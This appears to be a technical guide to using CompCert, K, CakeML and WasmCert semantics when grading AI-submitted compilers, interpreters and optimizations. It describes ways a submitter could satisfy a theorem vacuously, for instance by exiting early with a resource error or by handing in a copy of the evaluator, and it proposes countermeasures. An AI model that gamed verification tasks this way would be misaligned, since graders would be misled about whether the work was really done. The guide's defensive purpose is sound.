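Suppose a function writes a local array to a file and its event records the bytes as integers. The last property ensures that the event stays the same when the compiler moves the array into the stack frame. The full condition also rules out a library function that changes parts of the frame that have no counterpart in the source, such as saved registers.

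These properties are part of the trusted base. A grader who adds a model of a particular function, such as `read`, should prove that the model has these properties. If the grader assumes them instead and the model violates one, the assumptions are inconsistent and the theorem is vacuous.

### Where CompCert C and the C standard disagree

Inria's *Bytes and pointers in CompCert* points out that CompCert defines the behavior of some programs that the C standard leaves undefined. For example, signed overflow wraps around in CompCert. A program can also read a number through a pointer to a different numeric type, for instance to inspect the bits of a floating-point number as an integer, and CompCert's manual defines the result from the number's representation in memory. The standard mostly forbids such reads, and GCC's optimizer can assume that they don't happen. A compiler that makes the same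 assumption follows the standard but doesn't satisfy a correctness theorem stated for CompCert C.

Assigning to a variable twice in one expression is a third case:

```
y = (x = 3) + (x = 4);
```

In CompCert C the assignments can happen in either order, so `y` is always 7 and `x` ends as 3 or 4. Under the C standard, the whole program has undefined behavior because the two assignments are unsequenced. Inria reports that GCC 4.7.2 printed `8 4` for a program with this kind of error, which no evaluation order can produce.

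In other places CompCert C defines less than the standard. It does not model the bytes of a pointer, so if a program stores a pointer and reads it back one `unsigned char` at a time, the result is undefined. The standard lets programs copy any object byte by byte, so a hand-written copying function is legal C, but in CompCert C it goes wrong when it copies a pointer. A grader who cares about low-level code therefore needs separate tests for such programs.

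### Setting a single compiler pass as a task

CompCert uses eight intermediate languages between CompCert C and assembly. Each has its own semantics, so a grader can ask an AI to write one pass without the rest of the compiler. The following table is based on the compiler diagram in *The CompCert C verified compiler* (Leroy, 2020).

| Language | Main feature |
|---|---|
| Clight | No side effects inside expressions |
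| C#minor | No C types; simpler control structures |
| Cminor | Local variables that need memory share one block per call |
| CminorSel | Operations available on the target processor |
| RTL | Graph of simple instructions, with unlimited registers |
| LTL | The processor's real registers and stack slots |
| Linear | List of instructions with labels and jumps |
| Mach | Definite layout of the stack frame |

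RTL, the register-transfer language, is a good choice for an optimization task. *Module RTL*, from the CompCert fork Chamois CompCert, describes RTL's instructions as roughly those of the processor, except that each function has an infinite supply of registers. Inlining, constant propagation and dead-code elimination all translate RTL into RTL, so submitters have several finished proofs to learn from. They would prove the usual compiler correctness theorem, with RTL as both the source and the target language.

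CompCert's manual notes that the compiler does not yet perform loop optimizations, which makes them a natural task. Take this loop, written in C for readability:

```
while (i < n) { s = s + k / d; i = i + 1; }
```

The value of `k / d` never changes, so an optimizer might compute it once, before the loop. But if `n` and `d` are both 0, the original program never divides, while the optimized one divides by zero. In RTL for x86, integer division by zero has no result, so the optimized program goes wrong where the original did not, and the theorem is false. A correct optimizer must establish that `d` is not 0 or that the loop body runs at least once.

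The theorem about behaviours is enough for a standalone task. To add the pass to CompCert, the submitter should prove a forward simulation, because CompCert's overall proof composes forward simulations. Wang and colleagues report that an agent added several optimizations to the Lean port, including a limited form of loop duplication, while preserving the end-to-end theorem. A pass can use an unproved algorithm if a proved validator checks its output, as CompCert's own register allocator does when it translates RTL to LTL.

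With a single-pass task, the semantics of RTL becomes part of the statement, so the grader has to read it.

### Target processors and missing parts of C

CompCert has five assembly models, called Asm, for PowerPC, 32-bit ARM, 64-bit ARM (AArch64), x86 and RISC-V. The x86 and RISC-V models cover both 32-bit and 64-bit modes. Asm still uses blocks and offsets. It also includes a few pseudo-instructions, such as one that allocates a stack frame, and unproved code later expands these into real instructions. A theorem that ends at Asm therefore doesn't cover the bytes the processor executes.

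At the other end, the theorem starts from a syntax tree with types. CompCert has a proved parser, but the preprocessor, type checking and some simplifications of the source come without a proof. CompCert 3.17, released in February 2026, accepts nearly all of the 1999 version of C and parts of the 2011 version. The main gaps and restrictions are:

- It does not support variable-length arrays or complex numbers.
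- The functions `setjmp` and `longjmp`, which jump out of nested calls, may not work.
- It accepts `long double` only with an option that treats it as an ordinary `double`.
- Functions can return structures only if the user switches on an option.
- `switch` statements with labels inside nested blocks also need an option, as AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, notes. The option rewrites them in the unproved front end.
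- Reading or writing a whole volatile structure does not produce an event, so the compiler may remove the access.
- The semantics does not cover programs with several threads.

A grader can use this list to define the set `Supported` in the totality clause. The grader can also use it to filter tests, since a submitted compiler may handle features for which CompCert provides no expected answer.

### How a K definition works

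K is a framework for defining programming languages with rewrite rules. A definition has three parts: the syntax of the language, a configuration and the rules. The configuration contains everything about the state of a running program, divided into labelled cells. For a small language with variables, it could look like this when the program is about to evaluate `x + 1`:

```
<k> x + 1 </k>   <env> x |-> 7 </env>   <mem> 7 |-> 41 </mem>
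```

The `k` cell holds the code that remains to be executed. The `env` cell records that `x` is stored at location 7, and the `mem` cell records that location 7 contains 41. Two rules, slightly simplified, are enough to evaluate the expression:

```
rule <k> X => V ... </k>
     <env> ... X |-> L ... </env>
     <mem> ... L |-> V ... </mem>

rule A + B => A +Int B
```

The arrow `=>` marks what changes, and the dots stand for the rest of a cell. The first rule replaces a variable at the front of the `k` cell by the value stored at its location. The second adds two integers. The definition's author also marks `+` as strict, which means that its operands have to be evaluated before the addition. From this mark K generates rules that take an operand out, evaluate it and put the result back. The `k` cell then goes through these states, where `~>` means "and then" and the box marks the missing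 operand:

```
x + 1
x ~> (□ + 1)
41 ~> (□ + 1)
41 + 1
42
```

A rule includes only the cells it needs, so adding a new cell to the configuration usually leaves most rules unchanged. This helps with a language as large as C.

K derives several tools from one definition, including an interpreter that follows one execution, a search tool that explores every execution the rules allow, and a prover that lets some of a program's inputs be symbols instead of particular values. The prover can show, for example, that a given function returns the sum of its arguments for all integers. Unlike Rocq or Lean, it does not rely on a small kernel to recheck each proof, so the prover itself must be trusted.

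### The K semantics of C

Chucky Ellison and Grigore Roșu published their K definition of C in 2012, in *An Executable Formal Semantics of C with Applications*. They ran it on 776 programs from GCC's "torture tests", a collection meant to expose compiler bugs, and it handled 99.2% of them correctly. Those programs are valid C, so the result is evidence that the definition gives correct programs the right meaning, but it is little evidence of how the definition treats incorrect ones.

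Chris Hathhorn, Ellison and Roșu took up that second problem in *Defining the Undefinedness of C* (2015). A semantics can catch some errors, such as division by zero, by having no rule for them. To catch others, it must also keep a record of earlier steps in the program's execution. For `(x = 3) + (x = 4)`, it can keep a set of the locations written since the last sequence point, a place such as the end of a statement where all earlier side effects must be complete. The first assignment adds the location of `x` to the set, and the semantics reports an error when the second assignment writes to the same location.

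This extra bookkeeping nearly doubled the size of the definition. The resulting checker detected examples from all 77 categories of undefined behaviour in the core language of the 2011 standard, more than any other tool in their comparison. Detecting an example from each category does not mean detecting every instance, and the checker examines only the executions it runs. For instance, in

```
return 10 / d + set_d(0);
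```

with `d` initially 5 and `set_d` assigning its argument to `d`, the division fails only if the call happens first. An interpreter that always works from left to right misses the error, while a search through all orders finds it.

The figures from 2012 and 2015 describe the definition as it was then, and K has changed considerably since. In 2012 K executed definitions by translating them into Maude, an older rewriting system, whereas current versions compile them through LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. Before relying on the C semantics, a grader should check that it builds with an available version of K and then repeat the published tests.

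### Choosing a definition for each job

CompCert is the clear choice for proving a back end correct. It has definitions of the source and target languages, a memory model and simulation lemmas, all in one proof assistant. The K semantics has no matching definition of assembly code. K's prover also works on one program at a time, whereas a compiler proof needs induction over all programs.

The K semantics is strong at screening test programs for undefined behaviour. *CompCert gets a safe interpreter mode* (Cuoq, 2011) compared the K-based tool with CompCert's reference interpreter, which was then new. The interpreter also stops at many errors, and in one of the CompCert manual's examples it reports an out-of-bounds array access. But just before that, the same program computes `65536 * 65536 + 2`, which overflows, and the interpreter continues with the value 2. If a grader used that calculation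 to test a compiler that follows only the C standard, the compiler could give a different answer and fail unfairly. The interpreter also rejects some valid tests, such as those that copy pointers byte by byte.

The right screen for undefined behaviour therefore depends on what the tool is supposed to satisfy. If that is a theorem about CompCert C, CompCert's interpreter uses exactly the right definition of undefined behaviour. If the tool is only meant to follow the C standard, the K semantics is closer to what the grader needs, provided it still runs.

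Either definition can be used to judge a C interpreter by testing. CompCert's interpreter has an option, `-all`, that explores every evaluation order. The manual applies it to this program:

```
int x = 0;
int f() { return ++x; }
int main() { return f() - x; }
```

The possible exit codes are 0 and 1, so a submitted interpreter passes if it returns either. This search is practical only for short programs. CompCert's interpreter also supports few library functions, mainly `printf`, `malloc` and `free`, and it gives the program no command-line arguments. For a proof about the submitted interpreter, CompCert C is again the better basis, because the grader can state soundness and completeness directly in Rocq.

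### Licence terms

CompCert's licence allows educational, research, personal and evaluation use, but commercial users have to buy a licence from AbsInt, so CompCert as a whole is not free software. Some files are also available under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), which permits commercial use. Anyone who distributes a modified version of those files has to keep it under the LGPL or the ordinary GNU General Public License.

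The LGPL files include the definitions of CompCert C, Clight and Cminor, and everything in the directory that holds the memory model, the events and the theory of simulations. They do not include RTL or the Asm models. The cost of reuse therefore depends on the task:

| Task | Main definitions needed | Available under the LGPL |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a C interpreter correct | CompCert C | Yes |
| Prove a translator into C correct | Clight | Yes |
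| Prove an RTL optimization correct | RTL | No |
| Prove a compiler from C to assembly correct | CompCert C and Asm | Only CompCert C |

CompCert's proved first pass and its ready-made interpreter are also outside the LGPL list. A university can use all of this for a research benchmark. A company that grades submissions to improve a product probably needs the commercial licence for anything beyond the LGPL files. Translating the remaining files into another proof assistant may not remove that need, since anything "derived from, or based upon" CompCert is a derivative work under the licence.

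A company could instead write its own target semantics or use an independent one, such as the official RISC-V model in Ebner's project. The company would then have to relate CompCert's memory blocks to a processor's single range of numbered addresses, including the case where memory runs out.

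## Grading ML tools: CakeML

CakeML is a dialect of Standard ML with a semantics in HOL4 and a verified compiler. It avoids two limitations of CompCert. Its compiler theorem extends to the bytes that the processor executes, and the CakeML website lists every component as free software.

### The language and its compiler

CakeML has data types, pattern matching, exceptions, modules, and mutable references and arrays. Integers have no maximum size. A program communicates with the outside world only through the foreign-function interface, which passes arrays of bytes to functions outside CakeML.

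The current compiler has eight intermediate languages and produces machine code for six processor architectures, including x86-64, ARMv8 and RISC-V. Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, describe the languages that a grader is most likely to need:

| Language | Main feature |
|---|---|
| ClosLang | Last language in which functions are values |
| BVL | Simple functional language with pointers to code |
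| DataLang | Imperative, but still with unlimited integers and memory |
| WordLang | Machine words and a finite memory |
| StackLang | Stack of fixed size |
| LabLang | Assembly language with labels |

The CakeML compiler is a function in HOL4's logic, so HOL4 can run it on a program `p` and prove the theorem `compile(p) = OK(c)`, where `c` contains a concrete list of bytes. *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021) explains that users can then transfer what they have proved about `p` to those bytes, in a theorem that doesn't mention the compiler.

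CakeML's developers used the CakeML compiler to compile itself. A tool translated the compiler from a logical function into CakeML source code and proved that the two agree. HOL4 then ran the compiler on that source code, producing an executable that provably implements the compiler. CompCert instead relies on an unproved translation into OCaml and on the OCaml compiler. A submitter who writes a tool as a HOL4 function can use CakeML's method, so that the grader doesn't have to trust a separate compiler.

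### Running a function with too little and enough clock

CakeML's semantics is an evaluator with a clock, in the style that the first section introduced. In the source language, every function application uses one unit, as Kumar, in *CakeML*, shows. Take this function, and treat arithmetic as built in, so that it uses none:

```
fun sum n = if n = 0 then 0 else n + sum (n - 1)
```

Evaluating `sum 2` requires three applications:

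| Application | Clock before it, starting with 2 | Clock before it, starting with 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `sum 2` | 2 | 3 |
| `sum 1` | 1 | 2 |
| `sum 0` | 0 | 1 |
| Result | time-out | 3, with 0 units left |

Starting with 10 units also gives the result 3, with 7 units left. Owens and colleagues prove that whenever a run in their example language doesn't time out, extra units leave the result unchanged and are still there at the end. So a program that times out with one clock value also times out with every smaller one.

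The call `sum ~1`, where `~1` is ML's notation for −1, never reaches 0. Integers have no minimum, so the argument cannot wrap around. The evaluator times out for every initial clock, so the program runs forever under the semantics.

CakeML distinguishes three kinds of behaviour:

- `Terminate(outcome, t)`: the program ends after the finite trace `t`. The outcome records whether it succeeded, hit a resource limit or stopped because of a foreign function.
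- `Diverge(T)`: the program times out for every clock. The trace `T` can be finite or infinite, so this case covers both `Diverges` and `Reacts` in CompCert.
- `Fail`: the program makes an error such as applying a number as if it were a function. CakeML includes a proof that well-typed programs never do this.

The events in a trace are calls to foreign functions. The semantics takes as an argument a model of the environment, which determines the result of every call. Each program has exactly one behaviour in a given environment. A grader can therefore often require the compiled program to behave exactly as the source does, which would be too strict for C.

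### The compiler theorem and its resource clause

Leaving aside the details of each processor, Tan and colleagues prove the following:

```
For all CakeML programs p that cannot Fail,
  if compile(p) = OK(c), then
    for every behaviour b in B(c)
    there is a behaviour b' in B(p) such that
      b = b',
      or b = Terminate(Resource_limit_hit, t)
         and the trace of b' begins with t.
```

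The last two lines are the resource clause, which the theorem needs because of calls like `sum ~1`. Each pending addition normally uses stack space, so on a real machine the program eventually runs out of memory, although it runs forever under the source semantics.

The theorem also assumes that the machine starts in the right state, that nothing outside CakeML changes its part of memory, and that foreign functions behave as modeled. A short piece of unproved assembly code sets up the starting state, so it is part of the trusted base.

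One version of the theorem covers the whole compiler, including the parser and the type inferencer. It guarantees that the compiler reports a syntax or type error only if the program contains one. However, it allows the compiler to fail at the last step on any program, for example because a jump is too long for the processor's instruction format, so a grader still has to add a totality clause.

Even with a totality clause, a useless compiler can pass. Suppose a compiler translates every program into code that immediately reports running out of memory. This code's only behaviour is `Terminate(Resource_limit_hit, t)` with an empty trace `t`. Every trace begins with the empty trace, so the theorem holds, and the compiler never reports an error. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that users can see from simple experiments that the real compiler is different, and that a stronger theorem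 would be hard to state without exposing the compiler's internals in the source semantics. Myreen later called the resource clause an "irritating get-out clause".

A less obvious version of this trick is more likely. A submitter who can't get exceptions to work could compile every `raise` into an out-of-memory exit. The proof would still succeed, and tests without exceptions would pass. CakeML's own compiler does something similar for a legitimate reason. If a program uses floating-point arithmetic on a processor that doesn't support it, the compiled code exits early and reports a resource limit. This lets the developers compile the same standard library for every processor.

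A grader can limit this problem by allowing early exits only where the compiler needs them. In CakeML, only the translations from DataLang to WordLang and from WordLang to StackLang insert them. If a task ends at DataLang or earlier, its target theorem should have no resource clause.

### Proving that a program has enough memory

The resource clause also weakens what a user can conclude about a correct compiler. If the source program prints "y" forever, the theorem guarantees that the compiled program prints nothing but "y"s, but it might print only ten of them. *Do you have space for dessert?* (2020) presents a space-cost semantics, which can rule out early exits for a particular program. Gómez-Londoño (2023), in *Choreographies and Cost Semantics for Reliable Communicating Systems*, reprints the article, which gives four reasons for an early exit:

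- A new object does not fit into the heap, even after the garbage collector has reclaimed all unused memory.
- The stack is full.
- An object is too long for the field that records its length.
- The processor lacks an operation that the program uses.

The article defines a condition that excludes all four, and proves a stronger theorem for programs that meet it:

```
If p is safe for space within the given limits,
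and compile(p) = OK(c), then B(c) = B(p).
```

The user establishes the condition by reasoning about the DataLang version of the program. DataLang's semantics tracks how much heap and stack the program needs, using stack-frame sizes that come from compiling the program one stage further. It counts only live data, which is data the program can still reach. A program that prints "y" forever can therefore be safe even if it never stops allocating memory.

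The space analysis uses DataLang rather than the source language because optimizations that run before the program reaches DataLang can change how much memory it needs. For example, `sum 1000` needs about a thousand stack frames as written, but only one if an optimization turns the recursion into a loop. A source-level analysis would have to either overestimate memory use or duplicate the compiler's optimizations.

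This makes the condition specific to CakeML's compiler. If someone submits an optimization that runs before DataLang, the grader can check whether programs with known memory bounds still stay within them. A compiler with a different back end would need its own cost semantics. Each program also needs its own proof of its memory bound, and the article includes only a few such proofs, so testing is still the practical way to catch a compiler that exits too often. The cost semantics doesn't count memory that foreign functions use.

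### How an optimization can break a clock-based proof

CakeML's proofs use the clock to cover programs that end and programs that run forever with one induction. For each pass, the central lemma has roughly this form:

```
If the source program, started with clock k,
gives a result r other than Fail,
then there is a number x such that the compiled program,
started with clock k + x, gives a result that matches r.
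```

A result can be a value, an exception or a time-out, and a time-out matches only another time-out. If the source program runs forever, it times out for every `k`, so the compiled program times out for arbitrarily large clocks. A program that times out with a large clock also times out with every smaller one, so the compiled program runs forever too.

The lemma fails if a pass reduces the number of steps. Consider an optimization that replaces a function call by the body of the function:

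```
fun inc x = x + 1

inc 5        becomes        5 + 1
```

`inc 5` times out when it starts with clock 0. The optimized expression contains no function application, so it returns 6 whatever the clock is, and no choice of `x` makes it time out. The lemma is therefore false even though the optimization is correct.

Removing time-outs from the lemma would make it true again, but the proof would then cover only programs that terminate. Paraskevopoulou's agent ended up with this limitation when it ran into the same problem in CertiCoq. Ignoring the number of steps would be worse, because a compiler could again delete an infinite loop.

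CakeML solves the problem with an extra instruction called `Tick`. As Owens, Norrish and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Efficient Function Calls in CakeML*, explain, `Tick` returns the value of its expression unchanged, and its only effect is to use one unit of the clock. The optimization now produces `Tick (5 + 1)`:

| Initial clock | `inc 5` | `5 + 1` | `Tick (5 + 1)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | time-out | 6, with 0 left | time-out |
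| 1 | 6, with 0 left | 6, with 1 left | 6, with 0 left |
| 2 | 6, with 1 left | 6, with 2 left | 6, with 1 left |

The first and last programs agree for every clock, so the lemma holds with `x = 0`. Direct function calls in ClosLang and BVL also carry a number of extra ticks, which the program uses up between evaluating the arguments and entering the function.

Ticks do not slow down the finished program, because a late pass deletes them. Deleting them reduces the number of steps again, but at that stage the program is a finite list of instructions, so it can't execute ticks forever without also executing a jump. A program that runs forever therefore still takes infinitely many steps after the ticks are deleted.

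A pass can also increase the number of steps, and then `x` must be greater than 0. Tan and colleagues report that this complicates the proofs, and they design their passes to avoid it where possible.

The clock lemma, like any simulation, is not part of the target theorem. But a grader who designs a new intermediate language with a clock should include a tick instruction, because many ordinary optimizations are much harder to prove correct without one.

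### Setting an optimization as a task

ClosLang, BVL and DataLang are good places for a new optimization. For a pass `opt` within one of them, the target theorem is short:

```
If p cannot Fail, then B(opt(p)) = B(p).
```

Submitters can learn from existing passes. For instance, ML functions take one argument at a time, so `append xs ys` first computes `append xs`, a temporary function that takes `ys`. One ClosLang pass avoids this temporary function by creating functions that take both arguments at once. Later passes find calls whose destination is known at compile time and turn them into direct jumps. The main difficulty in proving such passes correct is that function values contain code, which the optimization changes, so the proof has to relate functions whose bodies differ. Myreen mentions that students have contributed optimizations to CakeML, so a single pass is a manageable task.

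The theorem does not restrict memory use, because these languages have no memory limit. An optimization could keep large amounts of unneeded data in memory and still satisfy the theorem, and the compiled programs would run out of memory more often. The grader should therefore measure memory use as well as speed.

### Setting a front end or an interpreter as a task

A front end translates another language into CakeML, and CakeML's compiler translates the result into machine code. The submitter proves that the front end's translation preserves behaviour and that the generated program cannot `Fail`. Combining these proofs with CakeML's theorem gives a result that covers the whole translation to machine code and includes the resource clause. The generated code doesn't have to pass CakeML's type checker, because the back end's theorem only requires that the program cannot `Fail`.

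Several projects have reused CakeML in this way. Kanabar (2024) presents PureCake, which compiles a Haskell-like language using CakeML without modifying it. Kanabar points out that reusing a verified compiler means depending on its theorems and trusted base as well as its code. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) presents a compiler that also reuses CakeML, for a language in which programmers write specifications alongside their code. The CakeML publication list also includes Brack, a 2026 compiler for Scheme. Kalas starts from a description of how the computers in a network communicate and, according to the CakeML website, generates one CakeML program for each computer. Pancake, a language for systems programming, reuses only the lower part of the CakeML compiler.

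The grader needs a mechanized semantics for the new source language too, and may have to write one.

The soundness and completeness statements from the second section apply directly to an interpreter of CakeML itself. But CakeML's semantics is already an evaluator, so a submitter could hand in a copy of it with a trivial proof. The grader should also require something the copy does not provide, such as a minimum speed on a set of benchmark programs.

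Tests for such an interpreter must account for CakeML's evaluation order. CakeML and ClosLang evaluate the arguments of a call from right to left, whereas Standard ML evaluates them from left to right. If two arguments of a call both print something, a correct Standard ML interpreter can produce the wrong output for CakeML.

### AI agents and HOL4

The AI-written compiler proofs described so far are in Rocq or Lean. One of them, the proof of Ebner's JavaScript engine, has about 485,000 lines of Lean. An agent that succeeds in those systems may not work equally well in HOL4, which has its own libraries and proof commands. CakeML's publication list, which extends into 2026, has no titles about proofs by AI agents.

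A grader can avoid HOL4 for tasks that involve only the source language, such as writing an interpreter. Myreen reported in 2021 that the developers had specified most of the source semantics in Lem, which generates definitions for both HOL4 and Isabelle. The grader can use the Isabelle version but has to check that it matches the current HOL4 version. The compiler and its theorem are in HOL4. Agents could port them to another proof assistant, as Wang and colleagues' agents did with CompCert, but the grader would have to audit every translated definition and theorem statement.

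A small new optimization pass is a sensible first test of an agent working in HOL4 itself. Re-proving an existing pass would be less informative, because CakeML's proofs are public and the model may have seen them during training.

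## Grading WebAssembly tools: WasmCert and its verified interpreters

A mechanized semantics of C can disagree with the C standard because its authors had to interpret English text. WebAssembly (Wasm) mostly avoids this problem because its official standard contains a complete set of formal rules. These rules have been a binding part of the standard since the first version (Rossberg, 2025, *SpecTec has been adopted*). According to the programme of ECOOP (2025), a conference on programming languages, every new feature needs formal rules, an English description and an implementation in the official reference interpreter before it can become standard. Researchers who define Wasm in a proof assistant therefore mainly have to transcribe rules, and a grader can compare the copy with the original almost line by line.

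### How a WebAssembly program runs

A Wasm program consists of modules, which contain functions, global variables, memories and tables of functions. The standard describes a running program by three components, written `S; F; e`:

- The store `S` holds all the functions, global variables, memories and tables that exist so far.
- The frame `F` holds the local variables of the current function and records which parts of the store the function may use.
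- The list `e` contains the instructions that the program still has to execute.

The stack is not a separate component. The constants at the start of `e` represent it, with the top of the stack on the right. The rule for adding two 32-bit integers is therefore:

```
S; F; (i32.const j) (i32.const k) i32.add
  →  S; F; (i32.const (j + k))
```

The sum wraps around at 2^32. Here is a short program that adds two numbers and divides the result by −1, without the store and the frame, which don't change:

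```
(i32.const 2147483647) (i32.const 1) i32.add (i32.const -1) i32.div_s
  →  (i32.const -2147483648) (i32.const -1) i32.div_s
  →  trap
```

In the first step, the largest signed integer wraps around to the lowest. The result of the division should then be 2,147,483,648, which is too large for a signed 32-bit integer. Wasm traps in this case instead of wrapping around. Execution stops and control returns to the host, which is the browser or other program that runs the module. Division by zero also traps.

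Wasm has no undefined behaviour, so a tool has to reproduce the specified result even when integer arithmetic overflows. Addition wraps around, so a Wasm optimizer may not replace `x + 1 > x` with "true", as a C compiler may for signed `x`. Dividing the lowest signed integer by -1 traps in Wasm, but the division instruction on 64-bit ARM processors returns the lowest integer without reporting an error. A compiler that translates `i32.div_s` into that instruction alone is therefore incorrect. The target theorem needs separate outcomes for traps, normal termination and running forever.

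### Why valid modules never go wrong

A host must validate a module before running it, which includes checking types. An instruction's type gives the types of the values it takes from the stack and puts back. For example, `i32.add` has the type `i32 i32 → i32`. If the example program lacked `i32.const 1`, the stack would hold only one value at the addition, and validation would reject the module. A jump can only go to an enclosing block or loop, and the values on top of the stack must then have the types that the block or loop declares.

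Watt, Rao and colleagues, in *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0* (2021), prove two theorems about these types:

- Preservation: if a well-typed configuration takes a step, the new configuration is well typed and has the same type.
- Progress: a well-typed configuration has finished, has trapped or can take a step.

Together they imply that a valid program runs forever, traps, or ends with values of the declared types, and so never goes wrong. A theorem for compilers from Wasm therefore doesn't need the `GoesWrong` line if it covers only valid modules.

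### Where the standard allows several results

Most Wasm instructions have exactly one possible result, but three exceptions can make a correct tool fail or a useless one pass.

Floating-point arithmetic uses special values called NaN ("not a number") for results such as 0/0. Many bit patterns count as NaN, and the standard allows an instruction to return any of several. This program divides 0 by 0 and reads the bits of the result as an integer:

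```
(f32.const 0) (f32.const 0) f32.div i32.reinterpret_f32
```

The result is 2143289344 or −4194304, depending on the sign bit. ARM processors normally produce the first and x86 processors the second, and both are correct. A semantics that defines division as a function gives only one of these answers, so the grader must either accept the other as well or require the deterministic profile, which Rossberg (2025) describes as part of version 3.0 of the standard. The profile fixes one result for each such instruction, mainly for blockchains and other systems that must replay a run exactly. If the grader requires the profile, the task description must mention it, because an engine can conform to the standard without following the profile.

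The second exception is `memory.grow`, which requests more memory from the host. It returns the old size if the request succeeds and −1 if it fails. Refinement allows a compiled program to do either. It also allows an engine in which every request fails, so a grader should test that growth succeeds up to some stated size.

Host functions are the third. Wasm has no instructions for input or output, so a module that wants to print must import a function from its host. Rao (2025) explains in *Designing and Maintaining an Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation* that the standard does not define the code of such functions and allows a call to have any effect that keeps the store well formed. Without further assumptions, a call to `print` could therefore overwrite the module's memory, and little could be proved about the rest of the run. The grader has to model each host function that the task uses.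 For example, it could model `print` as adding its argument to a log and changing nothing else. The log is then the trace that the target theorem compares.

### WasmCert in Isabelle and Rocq

Watt wrote the first mechanized semantics of Wasm, in Isabelle, for a draft of the standard. *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (2018) reports that the attempt to prove type soundness exposed several errors in the draft, some in the rules and others in the statement of soundness itself. The standard's authors corrected them before publishing it.

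Two definitions grew out of this work, WasmCert-Isabelle and WasmCert-Coq, which keeps Rocq's old name. Both define the typing and execution rules and include proofs of type soundness. Both also have an interpreter with a proof that its results follow the rules, and a type checker with a proof that it agrees with the typing rules. The proof assistant can export these programs as OCaml code, which a grader can run. The two projects differ mainly in how much they leave to unproved OCaml code, as the following table shows for the 2021 versions and some later additions:

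| Part of the language | WasmCert-Isabelle | WasmCert-Coq |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the binary format | OCaml | Defined in Rocq |
| Integer arithmetic | Defined in Isabelle since 2023 | CompCert's library |
| Floating-point arithmetic | OCaml | CompCert's library |
| Instantiation | Defined, with a proved executable version | The same; the proof came after 2021 |

Instantiation connects a module to its imports and creates its memories and global variables. The standard defines it circularly. Suppose a module imports a global variable `g` with the value 5 and declares another, `h`, whose initial value is that of `g`. The rule uses the initial value of `h` to create the new store, but it gets that value by evaluating `g` in the same new store. This is fine for a relation that only checks whether a given store is correct, but an interpreter can't compute the store this way. It has to look up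 `g` first, which works because version 1.0 lets initial values depend only on imported variables. The Isabelle proof shows that this procedure agrees with the circular rule. A submitted interpreter should come with a similar proof, because otherwise it is verified only for modules that have already been instantiated.

Even a semantics so close to its standard can contain mistakes. Wasm takes the distance of a shift modulo the number of bits, so shifting the 32-bit integer 1 left by 33 places gives 2. WasmCert-Coq treated shifts as C does, where the distance has to stay below 32. Meier, Jensen and colleagues found the error while proving a compiler correct (*CertiCoq-Wasm*, 2025). WasmCert's *Releases* lists more errors, including wrong signs for some zeros and infinities, and a typing rule that was too strict for unreachable code. Type soundness doesn't rule out any of the arithmetic errors,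 because a wrong integer still has the type `i32`. The official test suite catches many of them. In 2021, the exported Isabelle interpreter passed all of the roughly 17,810 tests for version 1.0, and the Rocq interpreter now passes the suite for version 2.0.

### Keeping up with the standard

A grader has to specify a version of Wasm as well as a version of WasmCert. In *Wasm 2.0 Completed*, Rossberg (2025) announced that the standard would switch to an "evergreen" model with continuous updates. In March 2025, both WasmCert projects covered most of version 2.0. Version 3.0 followed that September and added garbage collection, exceptions, 64-bit memories and tail calls, which reuse the caller's stack space.

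After WasmCert-Coq's update to version 2.0, its interpreter could at first read vector (SIMD) instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, but not execute them. Release 2.1.0 added tail calls, and release 2.2.0 executes vector instructions by calling OCaml functions from the official reference interpreter. This is enough for testing, but a submitter still can't prove that a vector addition returns the right sums, because the addition isn't defined in Rocq. Neither release adds garbage collection or exceptions, so the grader should leave modules that use either feature out of the set `Supported`.

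The packaged versions may lag further behind. Rocq's *package coq-wasm* (2025) contains release 2.1.0 and requires CompCert, so a company should check the licence terms before using it. For Isabelle, Watt's *WebAssembly*, an entry in a public archive of proofs, mainly follows the early paper definition of Wasm. A grader who wants a later version should use the WasmCert project itself.

SpecTec, a language for writing Wasm's rules, could remove much of this lag. *Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec* (2024) presented it, and the Wasm community adopted it for the standard in March 2025. From one source file, its tools generate the standard's formal rules and English text, an interpreter, and definitions for Rocq. People previously wrote each of these by hand, and SpecTec's developers found numerous mistakes in the hand-written English text. Version 3.0 is the first version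 of the standard produced with SpecTec. Rossberg also describes early work on generating tests.

A grader can therefore take the definitions in the target theorem from the same file as the standard, but the proofs still have to be updated separately. Imperial College London reports that its researchers have used the generated Rocq definitions to prove type soundness for versions 1.0 and 2.0, but not yet for 3.0. In 2025, people still wrote the definitions of numeric operations by hand, so generating the other definitions did not prevent errors like the one with shifts. The generated interpreter passed all applicable official tests, but it called the reference interpreter to read and validate modules. *P4-SpecTec* (2026) explains that the method used to turn Wasm's execution rules into a program relies on special properties of those rules, and does not work for a type system such as that of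 P4, a language for network devices. The generated interpreter is therefore useful for grading other interpreters, but not for grading type checkers.

### Grading an interpreter: WasmRef-Isabelle

Wasmtime is a widely used engine that runs Wasm outside the browser. Its developers test it by generating random modules and comparing its results with those of a second implementation. They first tried the official reference interpreter as the second implementation, but gave up because it was too slow. The interpreter follows the standard's rules so closely that its running time grows quadratically, and its maintainers preferred to keep that design.

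WasmRef-Isabelle is fast enough for grading and comes with a proof. Trela (2022), in *Extending a WebAssembly formalisation*, started from two interpreters that Watt had written in Isabelle. The slow one stores a module's memory as a list, which it must walk through to reach a byte, but it already had a proof that its results follow the standard's rules. The fast one uses mutable arrays. Trela proved that the fast interpreter refines the slow one. Together, the two proofs show that the fast interpreter's results also follow the standard's rules.

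The second proof relates each array to the list it represents. When the program writes a byte, the slow interpreter builds a new list and the fast one overwrites an array element. The proof shows that the array and list still match. This is difficult because two modules can share a memory, so a write by one must be visible to the other without affecting any other array. Trela handled this with separation logic, a logic for reasoning about which parts of memory a piece of code can change. The proof uncovered a bug in the fast interpreter's memory code.

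This method lets the submitter optimize freely, and the grader has to read only the standard's rules and the final theorem, because the slow interpreter does not appear in the theorem. A grader could also publish the slow interpreter with its proof and ask only for the second step. Trela (2024), in *WasmRef-Isabelle*, says this step took a few months as a fourth-year student project.

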